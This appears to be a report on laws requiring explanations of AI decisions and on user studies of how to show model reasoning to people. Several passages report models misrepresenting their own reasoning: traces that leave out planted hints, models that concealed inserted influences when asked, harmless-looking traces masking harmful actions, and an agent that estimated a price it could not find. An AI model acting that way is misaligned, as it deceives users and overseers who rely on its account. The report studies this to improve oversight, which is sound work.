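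The right in Article 86 applies only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Partly for this reason, a piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR will continue to overshadow Article 86.

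Whether Article 86 applies in December 2026 is less clear than most timelines suggest. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III but did not move Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, therefore applies to Article 86.

A deployer could still argue that Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so no system is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027 and Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. This objection seems weak because Article 86 refers to the Annex III list directly, and the legislators named the sections they wanted to delay, which do not include Article 86.

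The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed rules start in December 2027, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. This covers every scorecard now in use. Read literally, Article 111(2) means that Article 86 binds no deployer of such a system today and may never bind a bank that doesn't significantly change its scorecard's design. Public authorities get no permanent exemption, because systems meant for them must comply by 2 August 2030.

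Parts of the Omnibus also support the opposite reading. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, describe this grace period as a way to keep selling an unchanged system without extra obligations or certification. They deal mostly with the manufacturer's burden and don't mention the rights of someone who was refused with the system's help. Only the courts can settle which reading is correct.

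Until they do, a deployer has good reason to answer requests as if Article 86 applied. People may well ask, since the Austrian Sozialministerium's consumer manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), written before the Omnibus, gave 2 August 2026 as the start date. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that lobbied for the right, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 doesn't contain those words, but the Court interpreted the GDPR right in much the same way, so a deployer could write one letter to serve both rights.

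Article 50 requires much less, and it has clearly applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name, must design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include agents among their examples. People must get the notice in a "clear and distinguishable manner" by the time the interaction begins. The bakery owner knows that the agent is an AI system, but a supplier's sales clerk who exchanges emails with it may not. The clerk would learn from the notice that the buyer is an AI system, but the notice wouldn't have to include the reason the system chose another supplier.

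### The person affected: United States law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, cover every refusal of credit, whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. The lender must generally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

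Under Regulation B, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so "your score was 612 and we need 640" would not be enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of credit history" can therefore be a lawful reason even if the applicant can't tell whether the history was too short, or by how much.

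The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023, it warned them against picking the closest reason on a sample form when that isn't the real reason. Circulars explain how the bureau interprets the law, and the bureau can withdraw its guidance quickly, as it did with dozens of documents in May 2025. A lender should check that a circular is still in effect before citing it. Even if the bureau has withdrawn the circular, the statute and Regulation B still require the lender to give accurate, specific reasons.

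California's privacy regulator has adopted broader rules on automated decision-making. They cover technology that replaces human judgement, or nearly does, in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and lending. Businesses must tell people beforehand how the technology works, usually let them opt out, and on request explain its logic and how the output affected the decision. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties. Businesses may withhold trade secrets and, unlike the Court of Justice's ruling, the rules don't send disputes over them to a regulator or court. The rules may do little for people refused loans, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law.

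### The organisation using the system and the person overseeing it

A bank that buys its scorecard can explain only what the supplier has told it. Article 13 of the AI Act addresses this by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups and human oversight measures.

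Article 14 requires the system's design to enable the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these three articles applies yet. The Omnibus moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and countries were late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. *AI Act update* (2026), by Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, lists credit scoring and employment screening among the postponed uses.

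For the bank, the gap may last longer than a year, because the exemption for existing systems could keep an unchanged scorecard outside Articles 13 and 14 after 2027. But the GDPR already requires whoever makes an automated decision to explain it. A bank buying a scorecard now should therefore make the contract require the information listed in Article 13 and the figures behind each score.

### The regulator

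Regulators can demand much more than an applicant can. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its work, including material that a company calls a trade secret.

The Omnibus gave similar powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the AI Act. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. During an inspection, its officials can question staff and record the answers. A company that gives incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and one that won't answer risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

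The office mainly oversees systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The law assigns many systems from banks to financial supervisors instead. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that deal with discrimination, can also request documentation through the national market surveillance authority. They are entitled to receive it in accessible language and a machine-readable format, so a company can't assume that officials will accept documents in any form.

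### The duties compared

| Recipient and law | Trigger | Required content | Required clarity | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected, GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Request about a significant, solely automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied, and which personal data the system used | Concise, transparent, intelligible, easily accessible | 25 May 2018 |
| Person affected, AI Act Article 86 | Request about a significant decision based on an Annex III system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" | 2 August 2026, though its effect on existing systems is open to dispute |
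| Person dealing with an AI system, AI Act Article 50(1) | First interaction, unless the AI is obvious | That the person is dealing with AI | Clear, distinguishable, accessible | 2 August 2026 |
| Refused borrower, US Regulation B | Refusal of credit | Specific principal reasons | Specific and accurate | Since the 1970s |
| Consumer, California's rules | Planned use in a significant decision, or a later request | Purpose, logic, and effect on the outcome | Plain language | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
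| Organisation using the system, AI Act Article 13 | Supply of a high-risk system | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, risks and oversight | Enough to interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Overseer, AI Act Article 14 | Use of a high-risk system | Means to monitor, interpret, override and stop it | Enough to understand its capacities and limits | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
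| AI Office, AI Act Article 75a | Order from the office | Access to the system and explanations of it | Correct, complete, not misleading | 2 August 2026 |

### Understanding or disclosure

Some of these duties depend on what the reader can do with the information. An explanation under the GDPR must let people understand which of their data affected the decision so that they can contest it. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act likewise require that a deployer can interpret the output and an overseer can recognise the system's limits. Regulation B and Article 50 of the AI Act mainly require disclosure. A lender that sends accurate, specific reasons complies with Regulation B even if the applicant doesn't know what to do next. Article 86 and California's rules fall in between because they require meaningful or plain-language explanations but don't define how much a reader must understand.

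None of these laws sets a minimum comprehension score or requires anyone to test an explanation on readers. A bank that wants evidence that its letter meets the GDPR standard could give it to people who resemble its applicants and ask them which personal data the bank used, what change would have altered the result, and how they would challenge it. Wrong answers would show which parts of the letter to rewrite.

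### Status during a run

Almost all of these duties concern a decision or the nature of the system, so they give little help to someone waiting for an agent to finish. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, which the AI Act Service Desk says fall under the same rules as other AI systems. Article 50 requires a notice at the start of an interaction, while the GDPR and Regulation B require an explanation after a decision. Article 14 comes closest to requiring status information, because overseers can't monitor or stop a system without knowing what it is doing. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the bakery's agent, which buys paper bags, isn't one. If that agent is stuck on a login page for an hour, none of these duties requires anyone to tell the owner.

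## Choosing which form of the model's reasoning to show

The bank can calculate its reasons for a refusal from the scorecard, but the bakery's agent has no such formula. Designers commonly choose among six forms of output to show the owner. The table uses an invented example in which the agent has prepared an order for the owner to approve.

| Form | What the owner might see | Best case for it |
|---|---|---|
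| Answer only | "Shop C, 2,000 bags, $380" | It takes seconds to read and contains no argument that could sway the owner. |
| Raw reasoning trace | Four pages, including "Shop B needs five weeks, too late, try shop C" | The owner can catch a mistake that nobody has flagged. |
| Reasoning summary | "Ruled out two shops because of delivery times, then chose shop C" | People will actually read it. |
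| One-sided post-hoc explanation | "Shop C is a good choice because it delivers on Friday and fits your budget" | It can answer the exact question the owner asked. |
| Arguments for and against | The same sentence, plus "It costs $60 more than your usual supplier, and its page doesn't mention food safety" | The owner also sees reasons to refuse. |
| Sources | Links to shop C's price and delivery pages | The owner can check the facts without relying on the model's account. |

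A designer can combine these forms, for instance by adding links to a summary. How much of each to show is a separate decision.

### Reading the raw trace

The best argument for showing the whole trace is that a reader may find a mistake a summary would leave out, like the wrong folder in Pu and colleagues' interviews. But traces are hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people answers to questions about which events overlapped in time. Each group of 25 also read one kind of text with the answers: a raw trace from DeepSeek's R1 model, a summary of that trace, an explanation written afterwards, or a correct derivation produced by an algorithm.

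Readers rated their understanding of the raw traces at 3.46 on a five-point scale, and of the summaries at 4.55. They also found the raw traces more mentally demanding than the summaries (4.65 against 2.87) and more frustrating (4.58 against 2.04). These ratings show that people disliked reading the traces, but not that they judged the answers any worse.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on the same kinds of text. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the algorithm's derivations, which readers liked best, were among the least useful for training. The researchers conclude that traces should serve the model and developers should produce separate explanations for users.

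Better layout may solve part of the problem. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which a second model divides a trace into labelled phases and summarises each one. Readers can open any phase to see the original words. In a test with 18 people, readers understood the model's approach more accurately and with less effort than when they read the raw text. The test measured whether people understood the trace, not whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

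### What developers show in late 2026

A designer can show only what the model's developer makes available. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, checked several developers' documentation in September 2026. OpenAI's service for software developers offered summaries of the model's reasoning but hid the trace itself, passing it between turns in encrypted form. The services for three Chinese models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3, returned the reasoning text.

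Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) write in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, give users "what seems like a summarized version" of the reasoning trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reproduces two such displays, one from Claude with several steps and one from ChatGPT with brief explanations.

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning trace as reasons for hiding the trace from users. Hiding the trace makes it harder for outsiders to monitor, but OpenAI was concerned that training a model to write traces fit for customers might also teach it to leave out information needed for monitoring.

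In February 2025, Anthropic showed users the raw reasoning trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly to help them understand and check its answers. It switched to summaries with its next models that May, and gave preventing misuse as a reason in its documentation.

The training results from Bhambri and colleagues suggest why competitive advantage matters here. If traces make good training material, a company that displays them also gives that material to its competitors.

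Users of the hosted models therefore often see a model-written summary of the reasoning trace. The trace may already leave out something that drove the decision, and the summary may leave out more. Users can't compare the summary with the trace to see what was omitted.

### Testing whether the text reflects the decision

Even a complete, readable trace can misrepresent what produced the answer. The usual test for faithfulness plants an influence and checks whether the trace mentions it:

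1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a note that an expert favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces mention that the hint played a part.

If 40 answers switch and 10 of their traces mention the hint, the score is 25%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores on this kind of test of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

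A low score shows that traces leave out influences. A high score is harder to interpret because it covers only the hints that testers planted. A trace that mentions an expert's note might still omit that the model favours whichever shop it read about first. Some answers also change between attempts without any hint, so a careful tester repeats the question several times before attributing a changed answer to the hint.

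*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a newer test that puts the hint inside the trace. The researchers inserted short passages into the traces of three models, which processed the passages as if they were their own, and collected 45,000 samples. The passages reliably changed the answers, but when asked directly, the models systematically concealed the influence.

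So the trace does affect the answer, and an explanation written afterwards can omit something the trace clearly shows. If the bakery owner asks the next day why the agent chose shop C, the model's reply may be worse evidence than the trace from the original run. A designer whose model returns the trace should store it, even if the owner normally sees only a summary.

In a 2026 position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people shouldn't call this text reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues cite experiments in which training models on incorrect traces paired with correct answers could improve their performance. If a model can reach the right answer after writing an incorrect trace, a sensible-looking trace is weak evidence that the model followed the steps described.

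The insertion experiment doesn't refute this view, because text can influence an answer without describing how the model reached it. It does rule out the stronger claim that the trace makes no difference to the answer. The dispute is a reason to label the display carefully. "Notes the agent wrote while working" is a better label than "How the agent decided", because the designer can't guarantee that the notes are a record of the decision.

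Many users assume that a model's response shows how it reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Nine thought its responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, some because the response went step by step and others because it cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea.

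Interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, might one day give a better record. But Conklin and North cite a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which the techniques tested did not improve AI agents' predictions of how a model would behave in changed circumstances.

### Whether readers accept the right answers

An explanation's faithfulness may not determine whether it helps people notice wrong answers. Palod and colleagues tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Participants earned an extra 25 cents for every correct judgement.

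One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the raw trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The last column shows the acceptance of right answers minus the acceptance of wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
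| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the table, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong answers. If traces were merely persuasive, they would have raised both. The abstract calls traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative", because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right, but the table doesn't support this for traces.

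The abstract also says that only arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet the trace produced almost the same gap, and people in both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. "Persuasive" fits the one-sided argument better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points but of right answers by nearly 14.

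Arguments for and against stand out because acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7.3 points. Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements, from 25 people who each saw four such answers. For a percentage near 50%, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. For the difference between two such percentages, it is about 7 points. The fall is about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about three times in ten.

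The study gives no good reason to call traces uninformative, but its evidence that they help is also weak. Their 14.6-point gain on right answers is about 2.2 standard errors, but the improvement in the gap, which is what matters, is only about 1.5 standard errors. Both calculations assume that judgements are independent, but each person made eight, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The main text reports no significance tests.

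One of its examples shows a possible drawback of arguing both sides. R1 had solved an integral correctly, but the case against its answer listed errors people might make on such a problem, such as forgetting a factor of one half, though R1 had made none of them. A model told to find objections will find some even when the answer is right, which may be why people accepted fewer right answers when shown both arguments than when shown the trace. Specific objections, such as the $60 price difference, are more useful to the bakery owner than a reminder that prices can be wrong.

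### When traces made people do worse

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result in a larger study, *Explaining Too Much?*. They gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, and a chatbot that answered five of them correctly. People who saw only the chatbot's answers solved 6.18 problems on average. Those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11, and those who saw the full trace solved 5.46.

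The full-trace group also differed in other ways. Its chatbot ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small downloadable model from OpenAI, while the other groups used GPT-5. Its users also had to press a button to see the final answer after reading the trace. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the quality of the writing could still have differed, and some people may never have pressed the button. The result is a warning about one long trace in one interface, and doesn't isolate the effect of length.

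It is also somewhat unclear what those users were reading. Fernandes and colleagues treat the output of gpt-oss as a complete reasoning trace, whereas Palod and colleagues regard it as a commentary for users, which the model might have written after it had done its reasoning.

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale but made no significant difference to the scores.

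People in every group also overestimated how well they had done. The full-trace group guessed that they had solved 7.91 problems, about the same as the answer-only group's 7.92, although they had solved fewer. In written comments, some complained about the trace's length, and one had asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". About a fifth worked out their own answer first and then checked it against the trace, which is probably the best way to use one.

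The two studies also differed in how well participants could do without the model's help. Participants in the logic study beat the chatbot on average, so time spent on its reasoning could displace better reasoning of their own. Most participants in the exam study had little to rely on besides the model's reasoning.

### Ratings can rise while judgement doesn't

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to make the reasoning itself easier to check. A model solved mathematical word problems in self-contained steps, each with a goal, the premises it used and a partial result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. They could also correct a faulty step and have the model redo the rest.

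In the final sample, 80 people each checked two right and two wrong solutions, in either this format or the usual one. Users of the new format rated it more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, against 68% for the usual format. That difference wasn't significant, so there is no clear evidence that the format did harm, but no sign that it helped either. The structured solutions were also about three times as long. Both groups rated their trust above 6 out of 7, even though half the solutions they started with were wrong.

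Ratings of a single explanation can mislead in the same way. Palod and colleagues asked people after each problem whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the raw traces. But a different model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they couldn't have recorded how R1 reached its answers.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. Perhaps confused traces more often accompanied wrong answers. If so, the confusion was a useful warning that a tidied summary would have removed.

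### Mistakes that readers miss

Some errors in a model's reasoning are much easier to spot than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to each read one model-written chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. They had left some chains unedited and inserted an error into each of the others.

| What the chain contained | Readers who reported an error |
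|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Missing steps were also the most common fault in chains that six models wrote without such editing, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. Some of these steps may have been too obvious to state, so the real problem could be smaller. The result is still a concern for summaries, which leave things out by design. An owner who reads "ruled out two shops because of delivery times" cannot tell that the agent never checked whether the bags were safe for food. Designers can reduce this risk by having the software list the required checks separately and mark any that the agent skipped as not done.

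A second model is of limited help in finding omissions. It found 31% of them when told to look for errors in general and 90% when told to look specifically for missing premises, but with the more specific instruction it also raised false alarms on half of the clean reasoning chains.

Readers also responded to tone, reporting an error in 50.4% of the chains that used words like "might" and "possibly" and in 40.5% of those that used words like "definitely" and "without doubt". Their trust in the model and their agreement with its verdict hardly changed. Confident wording may therefore make readers less likely to catch errors without the effect showing up in a survey about trust. Removing "clearly" and "definitely" from generated explanations has no downside, but adding "might" to everything would make the word useless as a sign of real doubt.

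Seeing a contradiction can help readers doubt a wrong answer. In a second study, Kim and colleagues showed people wrong answers with explanations, three of which happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the other wrong ones. Only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, an editing step that removes contradictions without correcting the answer would probably make the answer more likely to mislead readers.

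### What sources add

The same study is the best evidence for showing sources. Each of its 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the model's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap in points |
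|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap is negative in the first two rows because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a designer wants. Adding an explanation to the sources restored much of the agreement with wrong answers.

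Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When people opened a link beside a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links also led to real pages that were mostly accurate and relevant, and a model that cites invented or irrelevant pages could make matters worse. For the bakery, the software should link to the pages the agent actually opened, which it can take from the log.

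### Choosing a form

The evidence suggests choosing the form based on what the person has to decide and whether they can check the answer in the time available. Checking means finding out whether the answer is right without relying on the model's account of it.

| Role | If they can check the answer | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The reasons and data the system actually used, so that they can correct errors | The same, with access to someone who can review the decision |
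| Operator | The answer with sources or the bare facts | Arguments for and against, with costly decisions going to someone who can check |
| Overseer | A summary beside the log of actions, with the trace on request | Arguments for and against, and the power to hold the action |
| Auditor | Stored traces and logs, and the results of hint tests | The same, with an independent expert |
| Developer | The raw trace, in a tool that divides it into phases | The raw trace, plus test cases with known answers |

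The studies mostly put people in the operator's position, so the other rows are based on what each role has to decide and on the faithfulness results. An affected person shouldn't receive a language model's trace as the reason for a decision, because the trace may omit what drove the decision and, in the EU, the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied". Overseers and auditors need the log as well as the text, because earlier research cited in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* found that some models wrote harmless-looking traces while doing something harmful.

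The exam study offers some direct support for showing only the answer to operators who can check it. Among people who said they already knew the answer, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, the highest rate of any group. The rate was 63.6% for those who saw the trace and 61.5% for those who saw arguments for and against. Few people said they knew the answer, so these figures are rough.

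For operators who can't check an answer themselves, the choice between showing a trace and showing arguments for and against the answer is close. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, 58.9% of judgements were correct with the trace, 56.7% with both arguments and 46.7% with the answer alone. The arguments are the more practical choice because they are shorter and a designer can produce them even when the developer hides the trace.

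The system's accuracy also matters. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and people accept them at the rates in the exam study. With the trace, they would accept 675 right answers and 54 wrong ones. With arguments for and against, they would accept 609 right answers and 47 wrong ones. The arguments would prevent seven bad acceptances but cause 66 more needless refusals. They would be worth showing only if a bad acceptance were at least about nine times as harmful as a needless refusal, which could easily be true of a payment the owner can't reverse but is unlikely for a draft email. The true rates are uncertain, so a designer should measure them before relying on this calculation.

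### Measuring appropriate reliance

A designer can run the same kind of test on a real product:

1. Collect cases with known right answers, including plenty that the system got wrong. Some of the wrong ones should have a missing step, since people find those hardest to spot.
2. Assign each participant at random to one form of explanation, with one group seeing only the answer.
3. Ask participants to accept or reject each answer, and reward correct judgements.
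4. Calculate the acceptance of right answers and of wrong answers separately.
5. Compare each form's gap with that of the answer-only group.

For the bakery, the cases could be past orders, including some that broke the budget or would have arrived late. Participants should resemble the real users and have the same time and tools for checking. Conklin and North plan a similar comparison of ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning and their own workspace. They intend to report separately how often participants accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

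Other measures can hide the result. Overall accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so in the exam study it was 60.4% with both the trace and the two-sided arguments, although people behaved differently with each. Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which depends heavily on how often the system is right. With the trace, false trust was 41.9% when half the answers were wrong. If only one in ten were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, it would drop to 7.4%, even though they were no better at spotting errors. A company can use false trust to see how many bad answers get through, but not to compare explanations across systems.

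The test needs about 800 judgements of wrong answers for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point change in how often people accept them, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if each participant makes several judgements. With only 100 judgements for each form, a team has the same chance of detecting a change of about 20 points.

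## Deciding how much detail to show

After choosing a form of explanation, a designer has to decide how much detail to show. The bakery owner could get one line about the order or a record of every page the agent opened. In several experiments, people who saw more detail made worse judgments than people who saw less. Showing everything may therefore be a poor choice, even though it protects the designer from accusations of hiding something.

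### How extra detail does harm

The simplest reason to show less detail is that people have limited attention. Supervising an agent means tracking a large and varied stream of information, often more than people can follow, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload.

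Extra detail can also hide important information. If a log shows a payment and a page scroll as one grey line each, the reader has to search for the payment, and may not know there was one.

A long account can also reassure people who haven't checked it carefully. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people review the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But one small step can make the result of a sensible plan wrong. In six runs of a task about aquarium tickets, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

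### Length, completeness and accuracy

A designer can change how sound and how complete an explanation is, as well as how long it is, though "too much detail" usually means too much text. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) defines an explanation as *sound*, or accurate, to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system.

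A short explanation can be accurate but incomplete, like "Ruled out two shops because of delivery times", or false, like "Chose shop C because it was the cheapest". A long one can be incomplete too, like four pages of reasoning trace that never mention food safety. Completeness also depends on the reader's purpose. A developer needs every step, while the owner needs every requirement and every side effect, which might fit in five lines. So a designer can often shorten an explanation without leaving out anything the owner needs.

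Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper, and after each song asked them why the system had picked it. The system chose artists by looking at similar listeners and chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. Some people got an accurate account of the trees, while others got a simplified substitute. The researchers separately varied how complete the explanations were, for instance by adding an overview of the whole process or showing 15 similar listeners instead of five.

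People who got the most accurate and most complete explanations achieved three of the top four scores for understanding the system. Most of those who got the middling version, which the researchers had expected to work best, scored near the bottom. People who got accurate but incomplete explanations also did badly, because they pored over the complicated trees and missed the rest. The group with complete but inaccurate explanations gave them the highest ratings for benefit relative to effort, but also had the three lowest scores for trust in the explanations.

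This evidence is thin because each group had only four or five people. The participants also had a researcher beside them asking questions, which gave them more reason to read than an owner glancing at a phone would have. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if users won't read the full version, designers should sacrifice accuracy before completeness. That may be harmless when explaining song recommendations, but it would be a bad rule for a loan refusal, where the law requires accuracy. There, the designer would do better to keep both and move some of the text out of immediate view.

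### When a fuller explanation backfired

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested three levels of explanation on 103 students in an online course. The students marked one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for harsh and lenient markers. The shortest explanation gave students their grade and identified it as coming from their peers. The middle one added that an algorithm had adjusted for bias and accuracy, and named the statistical method. The longest also showed the original marks and how the algorithm had adjusted them. Everyone then answered questions that Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6.

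| Explanation | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Middle | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Longest | 3.89 | 2.77 |

People who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally whichever explanation they read. Among the disappointed, the middle explanation restored trust, but trust fell again with the longest one. This doesn't show that designers should stop at the middle explanation, because Kizilcec measured trust, not whether people could tell a fair grade from an unfair one. Someone who saw widely scattered marks may have had good reason for doubt. The middle explanation also mentioned an "expectation maximization algorithm", which few learners could have checked. A refused loan applicant is like the disappointed learners, and a bank that removed the figures from its letter to keep applicants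 calm would also remove their means of spotting an error.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured judgement directly in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everybody saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which used either two or eight features.

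People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but they were no more likely to follow it on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

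The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected its mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone estimated the prices before they were introduced to the model. The lesson for designers is to flag unusual cases before the reader gets absorbed in the workings.

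### What language models and agents change

A formula with eight features fits on one screen, but a language model can write pages about a single answer. Length alone doesn't predict whether such text will do harm. Full traces may have done harm in the logic study by Fernandes and colleagues, but they did no comparable harm in the exam study by Palod and colleagues.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to shorten an agent's record without hiding its errors. Twelve people reviewed finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used for different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the order makes sense, because a checklist lets users compare the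 result with what they asked for, whereas a flowchart helps them judge whether the plan was reasonable.

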